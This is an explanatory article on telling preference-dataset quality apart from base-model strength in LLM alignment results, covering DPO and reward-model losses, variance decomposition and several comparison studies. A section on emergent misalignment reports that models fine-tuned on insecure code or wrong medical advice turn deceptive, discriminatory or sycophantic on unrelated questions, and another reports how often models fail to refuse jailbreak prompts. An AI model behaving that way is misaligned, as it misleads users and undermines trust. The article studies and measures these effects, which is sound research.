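# Separating dataset quality from base model strength in alignment results

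## What does it mean to say a dataset improved a model's alignment?

Aligning a language model means getting it to behave the way its developers and users want, which includes following instructions, answering helpfully and truthfully, and declining harmful requests. Models learn much of this behaviour from preference datasets, where each example contains two answers to the same request and a label marking which one someone judged better. Research groups publish many such datasets, often with a table showing that a model trained on the new data scores higher than models trained on older data. That table supports a claim about the dataset only if the dataset caused the higher score. The higher-scoring model may also have started from a stronger base model, been tuned more carefully, or been evaluated on a different test.

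### From pretraining to preference training

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of mostly web text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, whereas a model that has gone through the next stage replies that the capital is Paris.

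Post-training is all the training a model receives after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training comes next, and many recipes then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The amount of data varies widely. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 SFT examples and preference comparisons on 33,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million each of SFT examples and preference pairs.

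A model has usually been through a lot of training by the time anyone trains it on a preference dataset. The exact model from which the preference training begins is called the starting checkpoint. Two papers can use the same base model but start from checkpoints that differ a good deal. Lambert describes how the Allen Institute for AI raised the benchmark average of its small OLMoE Instruct model from 35 to 48 by redoing the post-training and leaving most of the pretraining alone.

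A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. One prompt in Lambert's book is "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." A brisk response tells the user to run through the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run, a couple of key points and some rest. An annotator who prefers the warmer response marks it as chosen. If another annotator chose the brisk one, the same text would train a model in the opposite direction. Annotators can be people, but in most of the popular open datasets a strong language model judges the responses.

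### How a pair becomes a training signal

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. There are two common ways to turn a preference pair into a loss.

The older route trains a reward model, a model that scores responses. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise comparisons, in which the probability that a judge picks one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores. For one pair the loss is

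$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. A reward model with parameters $\theta$ gives each response a score $r_\theta(x,y)$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a score difference into a probability. If the two responses have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. A developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

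Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual reinforcement learning objective: maximise the reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model. The best possible model under that objective has a known form,

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

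where $p(y)$ is the probability a model assigns to response $y$ given the prompt $x$ (with $p^*$ for the best possible model and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model), $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\big(\log p^*(y) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y) + \log Z(x)\big)$. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

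$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y_c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_r)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

The model in training is $p_\theta$. The reference $p_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint, and so the starting checkpoint sits inside the loss. (It matters on the older route too, since the reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a small scoring layer on top, but there it does not appear in the formula.)

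*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the loss in a form that makes the consequence easier to see. Let $\Delta_\theta = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_c)}{p_\theta(y_r)}$, the margin by which the model in training favours the chosen response over the rejected one, and let $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the same margin for the reference model. The loss becomes $-\log \sigma(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}))$, and each pair's contribution to the gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}))$.

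At the first step the two margins are equal and every pair has weight 0.5, whatever the model. The differences come later. In a worked example from Yuan and colleagues, $\beta$ is 1 and the reference margin is −3, so the reference strongly favours the rejected response. Once training has lifted the model's margin to −1, the weight has dropped to 0.119, although the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability. Now suppose another checkpoint starts with a margin of +1 on the same pair. An equal rise of two takes it to +3, where the weight is again 0.119, but this model had the pair in the right order from the beginning. The weight depends on how far a model has moved from its own starting point, and the same pair can leave two models in quite different places. (The choice of $\beta = 1$ makes the example vivid. At 0.1, the larger of the two values that Yuan and colleagues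 tried for DPO, the margins must differ by 20 before the weight falls that low.)

Reference models often put preference pairs in the wrong order. Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins on the training pairs of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model, an SFT checkpoint, and that checkpoint after further preference training. The stronger references misordered fewer pairs, but the strongest still misordered about 45% of them. Response length probably explains some of these errors, since the calculation sums log-probabilities over whole responses without correcting for length, and longer responses tend to come out as less probable.

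Rafailov and colleagues recommended using the model that wrote the responses as the reference model or, when that model is unavailable, first fine-tuning a substitute on the chosen responses. Anyone who applies a public dataset to a newer model is normally in the second situation. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) goes further and treats the quality of a preference pair as dependent on the model being trained, because its experiments found pairs that help one model and may harm another.

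### What differs between two papers

Suppose one paper reports 66 on some alignment benchmark after training on dataset B, and another reports 50 after training on dataset A. *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a comparison of two preference-training algorithms, opens with the complaint that studies in this area vary the data, the algorithm and the evaluation all at once, which makes the effect of each hard to isolate. A fuller list of what usually differs would be:

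- the base model, including its size and the text in its pretraining;
- earlier post-training. Yuan and colleagues run some experiments from SFT checkpoints they made themselves and others from official instruction-tuned releases. They label the two settings "Base" and "Instruct", so a model under the "Base" label has already been through SFT when preference training begins;
- the prompts, which may lean towards chat, safety, coding or mathematics;
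- the responses. For two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, Lambert reports that the chosen responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a version about fifty times smaller;
- the labels, since human annotators and model judges have different tastes (GPT-4, a common judge, is known to favour longer answers);
- the amount of data;
- tuning, meaning how many learning rates and values of $\beta$ each group tried before reporting its best;
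- evaluation: the benchmark, the judge, and even the randomness setting used to generate answers. Yuan and colleagues, following earlier papers, set this "temperature" to 0.5 for instruction-tuned Mistral models and 0.9 for Llama-3-8B.

A dataset's effect includes the effects of its prompts, responses, labels and size. Finding out which of these caused an improvement takes an ablation (an experiment that removes or replaces one ingredient). The base model, earlier post-training, tuning and evaluation are not part of the dataset, and a difference in any of them can make two papers' results differ even if they used identical data.

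### The causal question

A claim that dataset A is better than dataset B is a claim about two versions of the same experiment. Take one starting checkpoint $m$, train one copy on A and another on B, keep the rest of the training and the evaluation the same, and subtract:

$$\text{dataset effect for } m = \mathbb{E}[S(m, A)] - \mathbb{E}[S(m, B)]$$

$S$ is the score on a named evaluation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over repeated training runs, which the definition needs because the same dataset can produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that random initialisation and the random order of examples cause such differences, so it treats the effect of data as a change in the whole distribution of results over runs. Some training examples change that distribution a lot without necessarily moving its average. This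 could matter for a safety evaluation, because two datasets might have equal average scores while one of them occasionally yields a much worse model.

Researchers can copy a checkpoint and train each copy on a different dataset, whereas a medical researcher can't give the same patient both treatments from the same starting condition. The obstacles are the cost of training and access to the checkpoint. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a benchmark from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compares more than 120 SFT datasets this way, fixing the base model, training settings and evaluation so that only the dataset varies.

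"The same training" can still mean either identical settings for both datasets or an equal effort to find good settings for each. Lambert notes that the best $\beta$ depends on both the model and the data, so identical settings may favour one dataset.

### Splitting a score into parts

When several models meet several datasets, a simple additive model helps to keep the influences apart:

$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \text{base-model effect} + \text{dataset effect} + \text{interaction} + \text{noise}$$

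Here is a made-up case, with scores out of 100.

| Starting checkpoint | Before training | After dataset A | After dataset B | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30 | 50 | 42 | 46 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 70 | 66 | 68 |
| Average | | 60 | 54 | 57 |

The four trained models average 57. Those starting from Model 1 average 46 and those starting from Model 2 average 68, so the base-model effect is 22 points. If the two checkpoints also had different SFT, the 22 points include that effect too. Models trained on dataset A average 60 and those trained on B average 54, so the dataset effect is 6 points.

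If the score were only the sum of these parts, Model 1 trained on A would score 57 − 11 + 3 = 49. It scores 50, and the extra point is the interaction between model and dataset. A beats B by 8 points on Model 1 but by only 4 on Model 2, so the dataset effect depends on the model. *TabReliBench* (2026) uses the same arithmetic on models that make predictions from tables, but it uses datasets for testing rather than training.

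One of the two papers trained Model 2 on B and got 66; the other trained Model 1 on A and got 50. A is the better dataset on both models, but a reader who attributed the difference in scores to the data would put B ahead by 16 points. Those 16 points are a 22-point base-model effect minus a 6-point dataset effect, and the interaction happens to cancel.

Noise is the variation that would appear if someone repeated the experiment. Lambert separates evaluation noise, which more test runs on the same checkpoint can average away, from training noise, where a new seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run) gives a different model. With only one run per cell, it is impossible to distinguish noise from interaction. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits a two-factor model of this kind with one run per cell and includes any interaction in the leftover term.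 That is reasonable in its setting, where repeated runs give identical outputs, but repeated training runs give different models. If each score in the table had a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run, the 6-point average dataset effect would have a standard deviation of 2 and would look fairly reliable. The 4-point difference between the two models' dataset effects would have a standard deviation of 4 and could easily be due to chance.

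The sizes of these parts also depend on the choice of models and datasets. Two nearly identical models will show almost no base-model effect. *TabReliBench* found larger model and interaction shares on its regression tasks when it widened the set of models beyond a fairly similar group. A claim that data explains most of the variation is therefore relative to the models and datasets compared.

### Final scores and gains

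A model's final score is its score on an evaluation after training. Its gain is the final score minus the starting checkpoint's score on the same evaluation. Reporting gains seems like a natural way to remove the model's influence, and *OpenDataArena* describes the gain as isolating the value the dataset adds.

Neither a model's final score nor its gain measures the value of a dataset alone, because both also depend on the base model. On one benchmark's mathematics tests, training on the large dataset AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled raised Qwen2.5-7B from 39.7 to 77.4, a gain of 37.7 points, and Llama3.1-8B from 16.0 to 74.5, a gain of 58.5. The Qwen model finished about 3 points ahead, but the Llama model gained about 21 points more, having started with far more room to rise.

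Within a single model, comparing gains gives the same difference between datasets as comparing final scores. In the made-up table, A beats B on Model 1 by 8 points in both final score (50 against 42) and gain (20 against 12). Across models, gains can mislead as badly as final scores do. Model 1 gains 12 points from B, and Model 2 gains 10 from A, so comparing only those two gains would favor B, the worse dataset on both models. The starting score is still worth reporting, because without it readers can't tell a large improvement from a strong start. The choice of measure can also change a variance estimate. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the dataset accounts for 56–87% of the variance in final loss and 69–88% of the variance in improvement.

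### Three claims of different strength

"Our dataset improves alignment" can mean at least three things, and papers slide between them.

The weakest version of the claim that a dataset improved a model's alignment is that one run scored higher than another. Two scores from the same test are enough to establish this, but not to explain the difference or to show that a repeat would give the same order.

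A stronger claim is that one dataset is better than another for a particular model. This is the causal question from above, and answering it requires the same starting checkpoint and comparable tuning for both datasets, with enough repeated runs to rule out luck. That claim is enough for someone choosing data for that model.

The dataset-level claim, that the dataset is better for models in general, is the strongest. It needs evidence from several models, because an untested model could interact with the datasets strongly enough to reverse their ranking. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) sets a similar standard for methods that clean preference data, under which a method should improve alignment across model sizes, model families and training algorithms.

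"In general" can mean on average across models or on every model. Suppose Model 2 had scored 74 instead of 66 after training on B. Dataset A would then beat B by 8 points on Model 1 and lose by 4 on Model 2, so it would still be better by 2 points on average. But the owner of Model 2 would be wrong to choose A on that basis.

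## How much do results change when only the base model changes?

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 kept the post-training data fixed and changed the model, and the results differed greatly in all four. In the one study that crossed several models with several preference datasets, the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of data. To compare datasets across papers, readers therefore need to know which model each group trained.

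### Forty models trained on one dataset

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 starting checkpoints on HelpSteer2, a public dataset of responses with human ratings. The "base models" in the title are chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters that had already been post-trained. They ran the study partly because developers kept choosing the same starting point. In December 2024, about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, the most popular test of reward models, had started from a Llama 3 model.

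RewardBench contains about 3,000 pairs of responses. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better response higher, so random guessing would average 50% accuracy. The overall score is the average accuracy over four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

The team trained each checkpoint once with the Bradley–Terry loss and once with a method they call regression, which taught the model to predict human ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, then combined the predictions into a single score. They tried ten learning rates for each model under each method, so a model could not fall behind merely because a shared learning rate suited it badly. They then sorted the models into three size bands and compared the best model in each band with the Llama that most developers would have picked.

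| Size band | Training method | Llama checkpoint | Best checkpoint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3B | Bradley–Terry | Llama 3.2 1B: 55.6 | Gemma 2 2B: 69.9 | 14.3 |
| Under 3B | Regression | Llama 3.2 1B: 67.8 | Qwen2.5 1.5B: 78.6 | 10.8 |
| 3B to 6B | Bradley–Terry | Llama 3.2 3B: 56.9 | Qwen2.5 3B: 70.5 | 13.6 |
| 3B to 6B | Regression | Llama 3.2 3B: 77.7 | Qwen2.5 3B: 80.8 | 3.1 |
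| 6B and over | Bradley–Terry | Llama 3.1 8B: 68.7 | Qwen2.5 7B: 76.1 | 7.4 |
| 6B and over | Regression | Llama 3.1 8B: 83.2 | Gemma 2 9B: 88.1 | 4.9 |

These are the improvements of "3% to 14%" that Ahrabian and colleagues report, measured in points of accuracy. The largest one comes from comparing a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters to a Llama model with 1.2 billion, which is a little unfair to Llama. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen and Llama models in the middle band have 3.1 and 3.2 billion parameters and finished 13.6 points apart under the Bradley–Terry loss.

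The same two models were only 3.1 points apart under regression, so the base-model effect depends heavily on the training method. Some checkpoints ranked very differently under the two methods. Falcon3 10B scored 85.9 under regression, the third-best result overall, but 57.7 under Bradley–Terry. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 fell from 78.9 to 54.5, which is barely better than guessing. Ahrabian and colleagues saw much more overfitting and instability with Bradley–Terry training, so some of the low scores may reflect bad training runs rather than weak models. With one score per model and method, it is hard to tell. Anyone who tested HelpSteer2 only on that Mistral model with Bradley–Terry training would have concluded that the dataset was nearly useless.

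### Predicting which models will do well

The experiments took about 4,500 GPU-hours, more than most dataset developers would want to use to choose a starting checkpoint. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore checked whether scores on 33 common benchmarks could predict the outcome. Several had a correlation of 0.8 or more with the reward-model scores. The most consistent was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool language models.

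Even benchmarks with a high correlation were poor at identifying the best models. The team counted how many of a benchmark's top five or ten models were also among the top five or ten reward models. The overlap was fairly low, even for ANLI. This is probably because the 40 models include some very weak ones, and a benchmark can have a high correlation just by separating those from the rest.

A combination of five features did better than the best single benchmark, raising the overlap by 18% on average for lists of five to ten models. The features were two coding benchmarks (MBPP+ and HumanEval+), a test of recognising toxic text (ToxiGen), a test of following precise instructions (IFEval), and the number of parameters. The team fitted the final version to all 40 models and measured the overlap on those same models, so the advantage could be smaller on new ones.

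Pretraining data also seems to matter. The team measured the probability each model assigned to a million documents from five sources, including code, books and Wikipedia, as a rough indicator of its pretraining data. Adding these measurements to the five features cut the average prediction error from 3.2% to 1.7%.

### Five models and three data mixtures

Ahrabian and colleagues had only one dataset, so their results can't show whether the differences between models are large compared with the differences between datasets. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) varied both. The paper introduces a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. On most prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing earns 25%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues also trained 120 reward models to find out what affects the scores.

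The experiments used two public collections of preference pairs, separately and combined. The Tulu mixture has 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mixture has 80,000 pairs drawn from existing preference datasets. The design is crossed, with all three options run on each of five checkpoints of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The averages in the last row and column below are simple means of the published scores.

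| Starting checkpoint | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 66.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 65.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 65.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 70.9 |
| Average | 64.2 | 66.6 | 70.3 | 67.0 |

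The best and worst checkpoints differ by 5.4 points on average, and the best and worst data options by 6.1. These effects are so similar in size that it is easy to mistake one for the other. The combined data produced higher scores than the Tulu mixture on every checkpoint, but Llama trained on the Tulu mixture (69.4) outscored all three Tulu checkpoints trained on the combined data.

The effect of the data also depended partly on the base model. Adding Skywork to the Tulu data raised Llama's score by 3.4 points and Qwen's by 9.6, which took Qwen from well behind Llama to slightly ahead. The largest share of Qwen's gain, a little under half, came from "ties", a domain of 102 questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Qwen's score there rose from 62.4 to 87.6. Averaged over the other five domains, Llama still led on the combined data, by 72.1 to 70.4.

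Each cell in the table is the best of several runs, and Malik and colleagues did most of their tuning on the Tulu SFT checkpoint. That gave the checkpoint more chances at a high score, so Llama's lead over it may be larger than the table shows. The mixtures also differ in size. Scores fell when the team trained on only part of either mixture, so some of the combined data's advantage may come from its size.

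There were also big differences between domains that the overall averages don't show. In three domains, the data mattered a great deal whichever model the team used. Factuality scores were 8 to 13 points higher with the Tulu data than with Skywork on all five checkpoints. Skywork was better by 5 to 9 points for safety and by 7 to 22 points for "focus", which tests whether a reward model prefers an answer to the actual question over answers to slightly different ones.

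In mathematics, by contrast, Malik and colleagues concluded that the base model's influence was overwhelming, because Qwen scored 71.6 after training on Skywork or on the combined data, higher than the reward models they made from two 70-billion-parameter models. That conclusion seems a little too strong, because Qwen's advantage nearly vanished on the Tulu data, where all five checkpoints scored between 61.7 and 64.5. The domain also has only 183 prompts, so a ten-point lead amounts to about 18 prompts.

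### Earlier post-training

Three of the five checkpoints in that table are from successive stages of the Tulu 3 recipe, all built on the base model Llama 3.1 8B. Ahrabian and colleagues used the same checkpoints to see how earlier post-training affects a reward model. They applied identical regression training on HelpSteer2 to the base model and to five models other developers made from it.

| Starting checkpoint | RewardBench score |
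|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base model) | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 81.1 |

SFT added 11.3 points. Most of the gain came from safety, which rose from 64.7 to 84.9, and hard chat questions, which rose from 53.7 to 70.8. Two papers could both report using Llama 3.1 8B and the same preference data, yet differ by 11 points because only one started from a model that had already been through SFT.

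Ahrabian and colleagues also concluded that the later stages do harm, since the score fell after DPO and again after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues did not see this drop. When they trained on the combined Tulu and Skywork data, the base model scored 64.9 on RewardBench 2 and the three Tulu checkpoints scored 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7. The training method probably does not explain the disagreement, because Ahrabian and colleagues' Bradley–Terry scores also fell, from 62.1 after SFT to 58.6 and 58.8 after the two later stages. The two groups used different tests and very different amounts of data, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Both found that SFT helps, but the claim that preference training makes a worse starting point for a reward model rests on one recipe and one dataset.

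In Malik and colleagues' experiments, earlier post-training affected results more than the choice between two base models. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were 3.3 points apart before any post-training. Starting from the official Instruct version instead of the base model added 5.1 points for Qwen and 7.9 for Llama.

The starting checkpoint also affects which responses a reward model ranks highly. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had their reward models rank them. A reward model tended to rank answers from its starting model, or from that model's close relatives, higher than other reward models did. This tendency remained among reward models trained on the same data. A test that took all its responses from one family of models could therefore favour reward models from that family.

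### Using a reward model to train another model

Developers mostly want reward models for training language models, so a higher benchmark score is useful only if it leads to a better language model. Malik and colleagues tested whether it does, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy is the language model being trained.

The team ran PPO with 17 different reward models, always starting from the Tulu 3 8B SFT checkpoint. That checkpoint averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO.

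| Reward model started from | Reward model's training data | Reward model's RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, or both | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, or both | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The table leaves out three deliberately bad reward models, which the team trained on data with flipped labels.)

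The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the best benchmark scores but produced the worst policies in the table, barely improving the original policy. The nine from the same lineage as the policy gave results almost as good as one another's, even though their benchmark scores differed by up to 19 points. When trained on the Tulu mixture alone, the Llama-based reward model raised the policy's score to 56.4 and the Tulu-based ones raised it to between 59.5 and 60.7, so differences in preference data don't explain the gap.

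Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in post-training, so different base models can't explain the gap. The experiment included only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, which excluded Qwen models. The Llama-based reward models did better than all the others when the task was to pick the best of 16 responses from the policy, with no further training, so they were not poor at ranking responses. Changing the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not close the gap.

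Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting checkpoint instead of downloading the reward model itself. Three Llama-based reward models and one policy are not much evidence for a general rule, but they are enough to show that the same preference dataset can look better or worse depending on the relationship between the reward model and the policy.

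### Harmful data on eight models

The choice of model also matters when the training data is meant to cause harm. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that measures this effect, and applies it to eight instruction-tuned models and 13 datasets. Every model was fine-tuned on every dataset, though with SFT rather than preference pairs.

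EMERGE measures eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and leaves out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

The shift is the increase in a model's rate of bad answers divided by the largest increase possible. A model that went from 10% bad answers to 55% would have a shift of 0.5, because it moved half of the way from 10% to 100%. This scaling can change how large the difference between two models looks. Gemma 3 12B's deception rate began at 0.40 and rose by 0.35 on average, while Gemma 4 31B's began at 0.70 and rose by 0.12. The first increase is almost three times the second, but the shifts are closer, at 0.59 and 0.43.

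| Model | Average shift over 13 datasets |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 |

There is no clear relationship with size. The models ranked in a fairly similar order across datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 between pairs. The lowest correlation was 0.33, between a mathematics dataset and a medical one.

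To check that the bad examples were responsible rather than fine-tuning in general, Domingues and colleagues trained matched controls. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the control used the same prompts with good answers in place of the bad ones, and the same settings and seed. The controls had an average shift of −0.023, against 0.233 for the harmful versions. Ministral 3 14B had a shift of 0.275 after training on secure code, but no other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code dataset is the only control whose prompts mostly differ from those of its harmful counterpart, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of the bad examples.

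Subtracting the control from the harmful version gives the dataset effect, meaning the effect of the bad answers on a particular model. Because the controls were mostly close to zero, the shifts in the table approximate this effect fairly well, and their spread from 0.001 to 0.565 is mostly due to interaction between the dataset and the base model. The same bad answers changed Ministral a great deal and Qwen3.8 hardly at all. A developer who had tested these datasets only on Qwen3.8 might have called them harmless.

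It is less certain that the spread reflects how easily each model goes wrong. Part of Ministral's shift may come from damage to its abilities, since it lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, and many more of its answers became incoherent.

Qwen3.8 has the opposite problem, because the training may not have reached enough of it. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, called adapters, at chosen places in the network. They gave every model the same adapter settings, which in most of the models covered the attention parts of every layer, where information passes between words. Only 16 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers have ordinary attention. The other 48 pass information along by a different mechanism, which had no adapters. The team presents this explanation as a guess,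 since the adapters did train successfully and were active during testing. Training all of the model's weights would test it. Even without Qwen3.8, the largest shift is seven times the smallest.

The learning rate was also the same for every model, whereas Ahrabian and colleagues searched for a good one each time. Each combination of model and dataset was trained only once, with one seed. The published confidence intervals are very narrow (0.560 to 0.569 for Ministral) because they account only for the choice of test questions, and a second training run might well score outside them. The four models between 0.197 and 0.236 could easily rank in a different order if retrained. Ministral's lead is more reliable, since its average comes from 13 training runs.

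### Repeating the pretraining

The models discussed so far differ in many ways at once, including size, architecture and pretraining data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, isolated a much smaller difference. They used 75 base models with a billion parameters each from DataDecide, a public collection with three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, or "data recipes". The three runs on each dataset differ only in the seed, which sets the initial weights and the data order.

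The team gave all 75 the same post-training, SFT with safety examples followed by DPO, and did it twice with different seeds, for 150 models in total. They then sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 harmful prompts, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. These are the sources of the variation in the average non-refusal rate:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
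|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

The first two rows are both properties of the base model, and together they account for about four-fifths of the variation. That share partly reflects the design, because the post-training data never changed and so could not add any variation. The intervals are too wide to show whether the choice of pretraining data matters more than random variation between runs, and the pretraining data's share could be as low as an eighth.

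Chance variation between training runs can make a comparison of data recipes misleading. When Chang and colleagues compared pairs of recipes using one model from each, the order disagreed with the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. A single model's score typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 points, nearly as much as the standard deviation of the averages across recipes, which was about 3.5 points. Using three pretraining runs per recipe reduced this typical error to 2.0 points.

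Which prompts a model refuses depends even more on the pretraining run. After correction for sampling noise, the refusal patterns of two models correlated at 0.98 when they shared a base model, 0.81 when their base models came from separate runs on the same pretraining data, and 0.78 when the pretraining data differed. So, prompt by prompt, two base models trained on the same data differed nearly as much as two trained on different data.

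To test whether these results depended on one set of safety examples, the team took the three base models from one data recipe and repeated the post-training with an equal number of safety examples from other public datasets. The difference between sharing a base model and sharing only the pretraining data was 0.178 with the new examples and 0.175 with the old, which suggests that the refusal patterns don't depend on the original examples. The test doesn't show that the 49, 32 and 19% shares would stay the same, because it used only one recipe and so can't measure how much recipes differ. The automatic judge also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, while a check of its labels suggested 28%, although the variance shares include a correction for this.

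Finally, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more on their own hardware, with the original code, data and seed. After the same post-training, the refusal patterns of the original and the two repeats had an average correlation of 0.84, only slightly above the 0.81 for different seeds. Tiny differences in how the hardware calculates had grown over pretraining into a noticeably different model. Researchers who want to hold the base model fixed therefore need the original weights, because following the same pretraining recipe exactly will not recreate them.

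## How do preference datasets compare on the same base model?

In a November 2025 comparison of five public preference datasets, the best and worst scored two to five points apart on each of eight models. The same dataset came first on all eight, though its lead may come partly from having far more data. The order of the others is less certain.

Earlier comparisons of this kind used fewer models. In 2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* trained the same 13-billion-parameter chat model separately on 14 preference datasets. It found that synthetic data worked better than human-annotated data, and separate judgements of several qualities better than a single overall label. *LIONs*, also from 2024, covered 12 datasets and found that DPO improved with more preference data.

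### Five datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran DPO with these five datasets:

| Dataset | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | A general mixture of more than seven collections, made for the Tulu 3 recipe |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | High-scoring pairs from several public collections |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | Responses from 17 language models, scored by GPT-4 |
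| HelpSteer | 10,681 prompts | Responses rated by people for five qualities |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Working code with explanations, against the same code with planted bugs |

("ORPO" is also the name of a training method, but here it always means the dataset. "HelpSteer" is HelpSteer2, the dataset that Ahrabian and colleagues used for their reward models.)

TuluDPO contains many of UltraFeedback's prompts, so comparing the two partly means comparing TuluDPO with a subset of itself. HelpSteer came with ratings instead of preference pairs, so Djuhera and colleagues made the pairs by comparing average ratings. Two of the five rated qualities, complexity and verbosity, are not obviously merits. HelpSteer's results therefore depend on this conversion as well as on the original data.

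The main experiments started from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Neither had a public SFT checkpoint, so the team trained both base models on the SFT data from the Tulu 3 recipe. In the results below, "Llama" and "Qwen" mean these SFT checkpoints. DPO then made one pass through each dataset, with the same learning rate, batch size and $\beta$ throughout. ($\beta$ was 5, much higher than the values mentioned earlier, because this version of DPO divides log-probabilities by response length.)

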